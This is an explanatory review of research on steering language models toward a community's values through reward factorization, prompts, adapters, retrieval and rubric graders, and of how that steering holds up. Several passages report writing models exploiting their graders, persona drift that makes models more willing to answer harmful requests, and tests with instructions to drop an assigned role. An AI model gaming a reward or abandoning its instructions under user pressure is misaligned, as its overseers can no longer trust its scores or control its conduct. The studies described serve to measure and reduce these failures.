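Suppose there are two features, respect for tradition and room for individual choice. When the two sisters ask about their grandfather's three-day wake, reply a advises them to follow his wishes and scores 0.9 on tradition and 0.3 on choice. Reply b proposes a compromise and scores 0.2 on tradition and 0.8 on choice. A congregation that gives tradition a weight of 2 and choice a weight of 1 assigns the replies rewards of 2.1 and 1.2, so it has a 71 percent chance of preferring reply a. An online forum with the opposite weights assigns them 1.5 and 1.8, so its chance of preferring reply a is 43 percent.

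The congregation can estimate its weights from other cases. Say its members judge 25 pairs in which one reply scores a point higher on tradition and both score the same on choice, and they pick the more traditional reply 22 times. The natural logarithm of the odds, log(22/3), gives tradition a weight of 2.0. In 25 pairs that differ only on choice, they pick the reply with more room for choice 18 times, so choice gets a weight of log(18/7), or 0.9. These weights predict a 72 percent preference for reply a, although nobody has judged a case about a wake. With only 50 comparisons, the margin of error runs from about 49 to 87 percent, so the congregation would know which reply it probably prefers but not how strongly. Real pairs differ on several features at once, and logistic regression, a standard method, finds the weights that fit them best.

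### Why few comparisons can be enough

With B weights and n comparisons, the typical error in the estimated weights is roughly proportional to √(B/n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and the number needed for a given error grows in proportion to B. One of the systems described below represents each reply as a list of 4,096 numbers. Estimating a separate weight for each of them would take about 25,600 comparisons to match the accuracy of estimating eight weights from 50 comparisons.

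The n in this formula is the number of independent judgments. If 300 judgments come from 20 members and are equivalent to only about 79 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the error is nearly twice what it would be with 300 independent judgments.

The features come from a pool of other people's judgments. A neural network reads a prompt and a reply and produces B scores. Training adjusts the network and every rater's weights together until the formula predicts each rater's choices as well as possible. Researchers then freeze the network, and a new group fits only its own weights.

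The pooled data has to record who made each judgment. Barreto and colleagues also adapted a reward model that had learned its features without the raters' identities. It predicted new users' choices no better than a model with no adaptation.

The pool also needs many different raters. Adding raters lowers the limit that Barreto and colleagues derived, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of raters. Adding cases from the same raters can't bring it to zero, because extra cases don't change how much the model's average error varies between raters. If the raters are whole communities, a network trained on 20 of them may work poorly for a twenty-first, even if each of the 20 supplied thousands of judgments.

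### Tests on individuals

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on three datasets in *LoRe*. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, uses the same kind of mathematics as LoRA but for a different purpose. On PRISM, the dataset of judgments by people from 75 countries, they learned the features from 643 people and fitted weights for 643 others from about four comparisons each. LoRe correctly predicted 71 percent of the new people's other choices, compared with 61 percent for a reward model that treated everyone alike. When 20 new raters each supplied 50 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, the gain was between 2 and 6 percentage points, depending on how much data had been used to learn the features. They tested only how well LoRe predicted choices and did not ask anyone to rate new answers.

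In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested their method, PReF, which has the same structure, with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of answers, which set that person's weights. Each then compared 15 more pairs, consisting of GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77 percent). Because the alternative was always the default, some of the gain may come from qualities that nearly everyone likes.

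The rest of their experiments used language models to simulate users. A separate reward model for each simulated user needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well as PReF. When each user gave 40 answers, adding features beyond the sixth brought little improvement. PReF also chose which pairs to show, picking those for which the weights that still fit the user's earlier answers gave the most widely differing predictions. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones, so this method could reduce the number of comparisons a small community needs.

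Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model (RFM). They tested it only on simulated users. Each of the 500 users liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. RFM predicted about 70 percent of a new user's choices after ten comparisons, and it improved further with 30. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in the prompt. However, a taste for adverbs is probably much harder to infer from examples than a religious norm, and newer models have replaced both of these models.

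### A less favorable retest

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, using the same small model, Qwen3 0.6B, as the base for each. The table shows how often LoRe and a single model for everyone predicted new users' choices in the original study and in the retest.

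| New users | One model for all, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | One model for all, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with very diverse tastes | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Raters of Reddit summaries | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| People in PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% |

LoRe's 10-point advantage on PRISM disappeared in the retest, even though new users supplied about ten comparisons each instead of four. The two studies used different base models and may have built their pairs differently. A weaker base model does not obviously explain the change, because the single model for everyone did about equally well in both studies. PReF did even worse on the simulated users, with 94 percent accuracy on those in the pool but only 81 percent on new ones.

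The best method in the retest was the one Lee and colleagues designed. It treats a person's preferences as a range instead of a single point, so someone who has judged three pairs gets a wider range than someone who has judged 19. On PRISM it reached 61.6 percent, 1.4 points better than a method that ignores individual differences. The benefit for real people who supply a handful of comparisons could therefore be anywhere from nothing to 10 points, and the retest is a good reason to expect the lower end.

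### Evidence on groups

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced the first system of this kind for groups. It uses a small network, separate from the language model, to predict a group's answers to some survey questions from its answers to others. The network was trained on many groups in turn and learned which opinions tend to go together. It has no explicit list of features or weights, but it also relies on new groups resembling the ones it was trained on.

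The network was tested on 22 demographic groups in the United States and, separately, on people from 14 countries. It trained on 40 to 80 percent of the groups and then received 15 or 20 examples from each of the others. Its predictions matched the new groups' answers better than those of the next-best method, usually a language model fine-tuned to learn from examples in its prompt. The improvement was 7.1 percent for the American groups and 8.4 percent for the countries. Training on more groups improved the results. Putting a group's examples in the prompt of an ordinary model made its predictions worse than giving it none, but the models tested, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B, are long superseded.

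Collecting the fifteen examples would take far more than fifteen answers, because each example gave the share of a group that chose an answer. A community of 200 would need answers from about 65 members per question to estimate that share to within 10 points, or nearly 1,000 answers for 15 questions. The test covered only multiple-choice surveys in English, and Zhao and colleagues leave longer written answers to future work.

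Barreto and colleagues came somewhat closer to written answers by using existing reward models as stand-ins for groups, since each reflects the average preferences of many people. They learned features from all but one of these models, then used 50 comparisons to adapt to the one left out. In most cases, RFM matched or beat a single model shared by everyone. They kept only pairs on which at least three of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so we can learn little from the test about ordinary questions.

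There is also a mathematical reason to expect results on individuals to apply to communities. If every member's reward is a weighted sum of the shared features, then the community's average reward is also a weighted sum of them, using the average of the members' weights. A community therefore fits the shared features whenever its members do. It can also use all 300 judgments to estimate one set of weights, whereas most of the individuals in these studies supplied between 4 and 50. But averaging can hide disagreement. If half the members give tradition a weight of 2 and half give it −2, the average is zero, and the model will treat the community as indifferent to tradition.

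These studies covered individuals, simulated users, demographic groups and countries. None tested a small community that defines itself by shared values.

### Turning scores into answers

A reward model only scores answers, so the community needs a way to use the scores. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This works with a hosted model because the reward model needs only the finished answers, but generating n answers to each question costs n times as much as generating one.

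Selection can't help if none of the replies expresses the community's values. In the experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 15 percent of sets of four ordinary replies included a traditional one. If every reply had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4 percent, so a set of 16 would include a traditional reply 48 percent of the time, and a set of 64 would include one 93 percent of the time. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values would take much less computation than generating such large sets.

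A large set of answers also gives a poor reward model more chances to choose badly. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B generate 64 candidates for tasks such as writing a headline in a particular journalist's style, and measured how many words each candidate shared with what the person had written. The best candidate kept improving as the set grew, but general-purpose reward models achieved at most 23 percent of the possible gain. With some of them, choosing from 64 candidates gave worse answers than taking a single one.

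Ma and colleagues then compared their small scoring model with six personalized methods, including PReF, LoRe and Group Preference Optimization, using explanations of why a person would like a product or business. Group Preference Optimization scored highest by a small margin. But when they gave each user another user's fitted weights or examples, the scores of the trained methods changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt already contained a profile of each user, and they conclude that the personalization had happened before the selection began. A community can run the same check by selecting answers with another group's weights. If its members like those answers just as much, its own weights are not improving the selection.

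The other option is to train on the scores. The reward model ranks thousands of pairs of model-written answers, and DPO trains an adapter on these ranked pairs. After training, the model needs to write only one answer per question. Training can also teach it to produce answers it rarely gave before, but the adapter learns any errors in the scores too.

### Communities outside the shared features

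Suppose a nation avoids naming people who have recently died, and nobody in the pool cares about this. Two replies to a grieving relative score the same on the shared features of warmth, brevity and tradition, but only one names the dead person. Their rewards are equal for any set of weights, so the model gives each reply a 50 percent chance of being preferred, even after ten thousand more examples. Language models already do worse on small communities, which are probably the most likely to have such norms.

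LoRe also requires its weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. If a community dislikes a quality the pool likes, LoRe can represent that only if another feature rewards the absence of that quality. PReF and RFM allow negative weights.

The features researchers have managed to label so far are mostly about style. In PReF they included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", as expected, since the simulated users had been given tastes like these. Lee and colleagues learned features from real people's choices in PRISM, and a language model labeled those features with terms such as "Conversational & Natural" and "Empathetic & Principled". None of these features might capture a congregation's view of authority. Tests on simulated users can't reveal this problem when the new users are built from the same components as the old ones, as they were in the simulations for LoRe and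 RFM.

A community can look for the problem by fitting its weights on growing numbers of examples and checking the predictions against 100 comparisons it has set aside. These invented figures show what it might see if each member sides with the majority 75 percent of the time:

| Examples used to fit the weights | Accuracy if the features cover its values | Accuracy if a feature is missing |
|---|---|---|
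| 25 | 66% | 58% |
| 50 | 70% | 62% |
| 100 | 73% | 65% |
| 200 | 74% | 66% |

Accuracy levels off in both columns. It approaches 75 percent, the most any model can achieve against single votes, in the first column but stops well short of that in the second, so a plateau alone doesn't show that accuracy has reached its ceiling. The community can estimate its own ceiling from cases that several members have judged. With 100 test comparisons, each accuracy figure has a typical random error of more than 4 points, so only a large shortfall would be noticeable.

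The pattern of errors may be more informative. Errors scattered across topics are probably noise, but a cluster around mourning probably means that a feature is missing, and members' written reasons may show what it is. Barreto and colleagues point out that handmade features are easy to add to a model like theirs. For example, a judge model could score every reply on whether it avoids naming someone who has recently died, and the community would have only one more weight to estimate. Members who can state the norm that clearly can also put it in the system prompt. Members who can't can train an adapter on their own examples, since an adapter isn't limited to features found in other people's judgments.

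## Studies that compare the methods directly

A few studies have compared prompts, retrieval and adapters on the same test. A fair comparison would give every method the same examples from the same people, but most of these studies used hundreds or thousands of examples for fine-tuning and a handful or none in the prompt. When fine-tuning performed better, the result may only show that more data helps. The studies that compared retrieval with adapters are the exception, because both methods used the same records.

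### Value profiles from a questionnaire

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, steered a model toward the values of individual people. They used questionnaires in which 959 Americans rated how similar they were to the people in 57 short descriptions. The ratings give each respondent a score on each of 19 values, such as tradition and achievement, relative to their own average. They picked 152 of these value profiles that differed from each other as much as possible and had Llama 3.1 8B advise each person on 132 dilemmas, which a language model had written so that two values conflicted in each.

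Few of the 19 values matter in any one dilemma. For each value, a classifier gives the dilemma a relevance r of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies it by the person's score u:

s = u × r

The prompt instructs the model to prioritize the two values with the highest s and to give less weight to up to two relevant values that the person cares about less than average. Suppose a congregation scores 1.2 on tradition, 0.8 on caring for relatives and −0.7 on independence. If the classifier rates these 1, 0.5 and 1 for the question about the grandfather's wake, the products are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7. The prompt would then instruct the model to prioritize tradition and caring for relatives and to give less weight to independence.

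The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly each answer expressed each value, then used rank correlation to compare the order of those ratings with the order in the person's profile. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They separately used GPT-4o to rate whether the reasoning in each answer supported its advice.

| Steering | Rank correlation with the profile | Logic, from 1 to 5 |
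|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Only the relevant values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| LoRA adapters and the relevant values in the prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The prompts needed only the questionnaire, but the adapters also needed training pairs, about 137 for each value according to the paper's appendix. Language models wrote all of these pairs, and the researchers used DPO to train one adapter per value. When someone asked for advice, the system loaded the adapters for the two values it had selected.

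A small community could collect 137 pairs for one or two values, so this is one of the few experiments near the right scale. At that scale the adapters did no better than a good prompt, but combining them with the prompt worked better than either alone. The setup probably favored the adapters, because the training pairs came from the same collection of dilemmas as the test, with up to ten training dilemmas for every conflict of values the test covered. Judged cases from a real community would rarely match its members' later questions so closely.

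When Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped naming the values that should give way in their prompt, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30 (on half as many answers), about the same as with the full profile. They repeated the prompt comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the correlation was 0.06 with no steering, 0.21 with the full profile and 0.35 with the relevant values. Newer models have since replaced both of the models they tested.

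The loss in logic may be smaller than the table suggests. When 52 people rated a sample of the answers, the average fell from 4.10 with no steering to 3.88 with adapters and the prompt, a drop of 0.22 compared with 0.56 in GPT-4o's ratings. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o gave some answers lower scores for expressing values such as power and status rather than for weak arguments.

People also noticed less steering than a community might expect from the correlations. Another 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. The prompt raised the ratings for the targeted values by only 0.19, from 4.44 to 4.62 after rounding, and left the others unchanged. The researchers left the adapters out of this check because fine-tuning might also have changed the answers' style. They never asked the people with these profiles whether the advice reflected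 their values.

The questionnaire is the most attractive part of the method for a community because averaging members' answers would produce a community profile before anyone had judged a case. However, the average would hide disagreements, and a list of 19 general values doesn't include a norm such as not naming the dead. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say the same method would work with a list that a community drew up itself.

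### Recognizing what a forum values

The largest comparison on real communities strongly favors fine-tuning, but it has the most lopsided data. For *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, up to 5,000 from each. Half had scores in the top 5 percent for their forum, and half in the bottom 70 percent. The models had to tell the two groups apart but didn't write anything, so the test measures whether a model can recognize what a forum likes. A reward model needs to do this, but it is only part of what an assistant needs to do.

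The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen other comment, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-4o scored 0.58 with no examples and 0.60 with three. Its best score was 0.62, when the prompt included a description of the forum and the comment being replied to. Two 4-billion-parameter models with LoRA adapters scored 0.64 and 0.65 from the comment alone, and 0.70 and 0.71 with the same context as GPT-4o. ModernBERT, a small model that classifies text but can't write it, scored highest at 0.74.

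The prompts contained at most three examples from the forum, whereas fine-tuning used 80 percent of the data, or up to 4,000 comments per forum. Each adapter may even have been trained on all 60,000 training comments, because the paper describes training on "community-specific" data but lists adapters for single communities as future work. Either way, the study can't show which method works better with 300 examples. Even a simple logistic regression scored 0.69 when trained on a single forum's comments.

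The prompts could also have been better. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, harmless swearing and references that only regulars would understand. A moderator could describe such tastes in a few sentences, but no prompt in the study contained instructions written for a particular forum. One prompt asked the model to consider a general list of human values, but it scored no higher than the prompt with three examples.

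The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. The prompted models answered only yes or no, so their AUROC is the average of the share of valued comments they accepted and the share of other comments they rejected. A model that accepts 20 percent of the valued comments and rejects 96 percent of the others scores 0.58, though its underlying ranking of the comments could score about 0.74. The basic prompt encouraged models to answer no by asking whether a comment was in the forum's top 5 percent, when half the test comments were. Models given basic prompts rejected more than 80 percent of the valued comments.

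The fine-tuned models seem to have been scored more leniently. F1 combines the share of valued comments a model finds with the share of its yes answers that are correct. If the fine-tuned models had been scored on yes-or-no answers, an AUROC of 0.71 on this test would require an F1 of at least 0.59, but Goyal and colleagues report 0.49. The models were therefore probably scored on finer-grained ratings, in which case some of their lead comes from the scoring method. The comments also date from 2016 and 2017, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o.

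In Gerard and colleagues' study of war bloggers and American partisans, by contrast, one-line prompts did about as well as fine-tuning on the groups' own posts. Pretraining data probably covers those groups far better than it covers the tastes of a gaming forum. Across five answers to each question, the steered models also kept to one stance more consistently than the unsteered ones.

### Expert feedback as a rubric or as training data

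In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks where quality is a matter of judgment and an expert can review only a small part of the model's output. Qwen3 8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments. A stronger Claude model replaced the human expert, writing detailed feedback on each piece and scoring it out of 100.

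In most of the experiments, a smaller grader learned from the expert, either by following a rubric (a written guide to grading) or by being fine-tuned on the expert's feedback. The grader then scored thousands of new pieces, and reinforcement learning trained the writing model to earn higher scores. The experiments therefore compare ways to steer the grader, and the writing model's weights changed in both cases.

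Training the writer directly on about 100,000 or more of the expert's own scores gave the best result, a gain of 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton report the other methods as a share of that gain:

share recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

| Method | Pieces the expert reviewed | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, plans |
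|---|---|---|---|
| Grader with only the basic instructions | A few, to decide when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| Repeatedly revising the writer's prompt | Hundreds to thousands | 0% | 25% |
| Grader with a rubric | About 3,000 for stories | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned grader, least data | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned grader, most data | 20,000, then 10,000 per update (stories); 6,000, then 3,000 (plans) | 100% | 100% |

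The methods again used unequal numbers of reviews, and even the smallest number was more than most small communities could collect. Based on the stated ratio to direct training, the smallest fine-tuning run for stories took about 7,500 reviews in all, two and a half times as many as the rubrics. Fine-tuning on the expert's full feedback also made the grader agree less with the expert at first, so it needed thousands of reviews to recover and might never have done so with 300.

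Writing the rubrics took far fewer than 3,000 reviews, because a strong model drafted each one from only ten reviewed pieces. Most of the remaining reviews went to choosing among 20 rubrics and checking whether training had gone too far, since a writing model eventually learns to score well with the grader in ways the expert dislikes. Later rounds of rubric writing added little, so a community copying this method could stop after one. For the research plans, however, the rubrics did no better than the grader's basic instructions.

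Revising the writer's prompt is the method closest to what a community would do with a system prompt and a few hundred judgments. It failed completely for Qwen's stories but recovered a quarter of the gain for Haiku's plans. Haiku, the stronger model, may have been better at following written guidance, but the tasks also differed.

The clearest lesson for a community is that written feedback can be more useful than scores. Ye and Benton trained one grader for the stories on scores alone, using as much data as in the most expensive setting, but the writing model learned to exploit it within 200 training steps after every update. Graders that learned only from written feedback recovered about 80 percent of the gain with the smallest amount of data, the same as graders that had both kinds of feedback. This supports asking members for reasons, although a member's one-sentence reason contains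 much less than the reports these graders learned from.

The expert was also a single model, and its repeated scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. A community's members, by contrast, may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable at all. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

### Retrieval and adapters with the same records

Research on personalization offers the fairest comparisons, because retrieval and fine-tuning can both use all of a user's past records. Salemi and Zamani (2024) compared the two on seven datasets in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning...*. On average, retrieval improved on the unpersonalized model by 14.92 percent, training a small set of weights for each user improved on it by 1.07 percent, and combining the two improved on it by 15.98 percent. Fine-tuning worked better for users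 with more data, so Salemi and Zamani recommend retrieval for those with little.

Adapters look better when every user has a long history. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected the 100 most active users for each of seven tasks, such as tagging movies and writing headlines. These users' histories averaged 56 to 960 items, depending on the task. They first trained Llama 2 7B on the task using other users' data. Adapters alone then beat the best retrieval setting on only two of the seven tasks, but adapters combined with retrieval beat retrieval alone on all seven, often by a small margin.

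In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran both methods with Llama 3.1 8B on six of the tasks. Adapters alone did better on two, equally well on one and slightly worse on three. Combining the methods was less reliable this time. On movie tagging, adding retrieval reduced the adapters' accuracy from 68 to 54 percent.

The content of the records may explain these mixed results better than their number. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate*, again used Llama 2 7B and grouped users by how similar each user's past items were to one another. On movie tagging, retrieval was 59.4 percent accurate and adapters 52.7 percent for users with the most varied histories. For users with the most uniform histories, retrieval was 66.7 percent accurate and adapters 68.0 percent. The size of a user's history had little effect on which method was more accurate.

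An adapter learns what many items have in common, so unusual items mostly add noise to its training, but retrieval can use them whenever a similar question comes up. Yang and colleagues therefore trained an adapter on each user's most typical items and kept the rest for retrieval. The best split for users with the most varied histories put 30 percent of the items into the adapter and raised accuracy to 60.9 percent. For users with the most uniform histories, it put in 80 percent and accuracy reached 69.2 percent. They chose these proportions using the test questions, but the resulting rule also did better on four other tasks.

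By this reasoning, an adapter would suit a patients' group whose cases nearly all concern side effects, and retrieval would suit a congregation whose cases range from weddings to lending money. The division would also save time, because retrieving four texts more than doubled the average response time and questions close to the typical items didn't need retrieval.

Adapters kept somewhat more of their benefit than retrieval did when the store contained nothing close to the question. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 past items least similar to each user's current question. On a task of writing titles for scholarly papers, retrieval's word-overlap score fell from 0.505 to 0.475, about the same as with no personalization. The adapter's score fell from 0.519 to 0.493, still above the score without personalization. An adapter could therefore help with rarer questions that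 a store of 300 cases doesn't cover.

These tasks score a model on how well it predicts what one person would write or choose, and a person's taste in headlines is much simpler than a community's view of authority. The main tests in the three Llama studies also used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may use retrieved examples better.

### Where fine-tuning overtakes prompting

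The table puts the comparisons side by side. It includes the earlier comparison of written rules with DPO by Krishnan and colleagues.

| Study | Methods and examples used | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Prompt: a questionnaire, no examples. LoRA: about 137 pairs per value | Correlation of 0.37 with the prompt, 0.38 with LoRA, 0.52 with both | Model-written dilemmas; people noticed only a small effect from the prompt |
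| Krishnan and colleagues | Written rules: 20 pairs. DPO: about 1,000 pairs | Beat the base model 70% and 71% of the time | Unreliable judge model |
| Goyal and colleagues | Prompt: up to 3 comments. LoRA: thousands | AUROC of up to 0.62 and 0.71 | Recognizing comments only; possibly uneven scoring |
| Ye and Benton | Rubric: about 3,000 reviews. Fine-tuned grader: about 7,500 | Recovered up to 35% and about 80% of the gain on stories | The expert was a model |
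| Gerard and colleagues | Prompt: one line. Fine-tuning: the group's own posts | Both close to the group's reactions | Groups that models already know well |
| Salemi and Zamani | Retrieval and fine-tuning: the same user records | Gains of 14.9% and 1.1% | Individuals, not communities |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrieval and adapters: the same user records | Retrieval won on varied records, adapters on uniform ones | Old model; individuals' habits |

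With up to about 140 examples per value, fine-tuning on its own has shown no advantage over a carefully written prompt. It did better than prompting in both studies that used several thousand. The point where it starts to do better probably lies between these amounts, but no study has looked for it by giving both methods the same examples in increasing numbers.

The DPO results suggest that the amount of data fine-tuning needs to overtake written rules depends on how varied the community's preferences are. When each method was compared with the base model, training on 1,000 pairs clearly beat rules inferred from 20 only on general requests, which a few rules couldn't cover. Fine-tuning may therefore need no more than about 1,000 examples to overtake written rules when preferences are varied and hard to summarize, but many more when a page of rules covers most of them. Retrieval also handles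 varied cases and needs no training, so an adapter has to beat a prompt with retrieved cases too. Neither Krishnan and colleagues nor Ye and Benton gave the writing model such a prompt.

Stronger base models could raise or lower the amount of data at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting. Haiku gained more than Qwen from a revised prompt, which favors prompting. But Haiku also reached the full gain from fine-tuning with the smallest budget, while Qwen reached only 80 percent of it.

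## How long each kind of steering lasts

Most of these comparisons measured adherence right after steering, on single questions. In daily use, conversations can run to dozens of messages, and some users will try to talk the model out of the community's values. Further training may also weaken those values, and the developer will eventually retire the base model.

### Long conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which models drifted from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation and gradually returned to their defaults.

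One proposed reason that a system prompt loses influence during a long conversation is that it becomes a smaller part of the text the model processes. To predict each token, the model's attention layers give every earlier token a weight, and in each calculation the weights add up to 1. If all tokens had equal weight, a 400-token system prompt would receive 80 percent of the total when the conversation was 100 tokens long and 9 percent when it was 4,000. Trained models don't weigh tokens equally, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Another proposed reason is that training rewards models for agreeing with users, and a longer conversation contains more user statements to agree with.

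Leins and colleagues tested whether reminders help. They gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a system prompt describing a student with ADHD, and had each chat with another model about the student's day at school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages. After every four messages, judge models scored the latest ones on an 18-item scale of ADHD symptoms that runs from 0 to 54.

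| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two fixed sentences, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two fixed sentences, when scores had shifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description again, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description again, when scores had shifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about the behavior that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

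Sending a reminder only when the scores shifted worked no better overall than sending one after messages 8, 16 and 24, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. A community can therefore repeat its system prompt on a fixed schedule without monitoring the scores.

The effect of the reminders wore off quickly. When the full description came on a schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the four messages after each reminder and fell by 5.2 over stretches without one, though the 5.2 includes the decline before the first reminder. The software removed each reminder after one reply, and leaving it in the conversation might make the effect last longer.

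The most effective reminders came from a separate model that compared the student's recent symptoms with the earlier ones and wrote two to four sentences about what had changed. Leins and colleagues did not test which part of this procedure produced the benefit. A community could similarly have a judge model check recent replies against its constitution and name any principle they no longer follow.

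ADHD symptoms are not values, and the experiment left out milder roles because they barely drift. If a community's values are close to the model's defaults, the model would probably drift less too.

Drift also affects the manner developers train into their models. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, took a real programming session with 1,242 user messages and 9,643 steps by an AI agent. At 12 points they copied the session so far, asked a model an unrelated question and discarded the copy, so that the question couldn't affect what came later. They also asked the questions after meaningless filler of the same length. In one case, they asked a model for its favorite programming language. After the filler it replied that it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python.

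A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to the usual assistant manner. For 17 of 23 models, the average score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The gap usually appeared early and did not keep growing. The gap also remained after compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary. It changed by an average of only 0.03 points across 169 compactions in 57 sessions.

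Length alone can't explain this result, because the filler was just as long. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the session itself, so the models seem to respond to the kind of text they have been reading. The size of the effect is less certain. When five judge models scored answers from the larger set of sessions, the average gap was positive with some judges and negative with others. The gap also varies widely among newer models. In a September 2026 extension, it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

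A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly every model's scores close to the maximum, and the benefit didn't noticeably fade over the stretch Ding and colleagues tested. But the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is very close to what the judge was checking for, and an example of a correctly formatted answer. On other formatting tasks, a reminder with the same structure but nothing about the assistant's character worked equally well.

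The developers of these models had far more training data than any community has, yet the manner they trained into the models still shifted. So training values into the weights does not guarantee that those values won't drift, though neither experiment tested a community's values.

Some subjects cause more drift than others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far the internal activity of three open models moved from its usual state as an assistant toward the activity they show when playing other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the activity stayed near normal during coding and writing tasks, but moved away when users described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Models further from their usual state were more likely to answer a harmful request. A patients' group or a congregation should therefore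 include long, emotional conversations in its tests.

The content of a user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on this scale. This suggests that recent text matters most, which may be why repeating a system prompt helps. Retrieval could help for the same reason if the software places the cases beside each new question. Fixed examples at the start of the prompt get further away as the conversation grows. None of these studies tested whether retrieval reduces drift.

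### Pressure from users

Some users will directly ask the model to set its instructions aside. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared how system prompts, activation steering and training from a constitution hold up against this. Activation steering adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity while it writes, so it requires open weights. Each constitution had about ten handwritten statements in the first person, describing a character such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. The training had four steps:

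1. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model being trained answered the same prompts without it.
2. DPO trained a LoRA adapter to make the larger model's answers more likely than the small model's own.
3. The adapted model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself.
4. SFT on these 12,000 texts produced a second adapter, and the researchers merged the two.

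A community could copy this by having its members write the ten statements and a few prompts for each, and having models generate the rest. Members wouldn't have to judge any cases.

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters into each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions to drop any role. A classifier then predicted from each answer which of the 11 characters the model was supposed to have. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Activation steering held up much better on two of the models but poorly on Qwen2.5 7B, and it sometimes produced exaggerated or incoherent text. The full training held up best on average.

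The texts the models wrote about themselves contributed to this. In another test, the original model gave the first reply and the trained model continued the conversation. The classifier's F1 score for recognizing the intended character in the continuation was 0.66 to 0.84 after the DPO step alone, and 0.86 to 0.95 after all four steps. This kind of training can apparently help a model return to its character after a reply that departed from it.

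Most of these characters were defined by tone, which a classifier can detect easily. A model could keep sounding loving while giving advice the community rejects. The models were also small, and a system prompt might hold up better in a larger one.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to testing values in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and caution in realistic conversations, which made up 5 percent of the training data. They then told this model, and one trained for the same amount without those conversations, to give poor medical guidance. The instruction lowered the average score of the model trained on the traits from 0.455 to 0.336, and the other model's from 0.395 to 0.144. An instruction to be careful and helpful raised both scores by about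 0.09, so the training made the model harder to push toward harm without making it less responsive to instructions in general.

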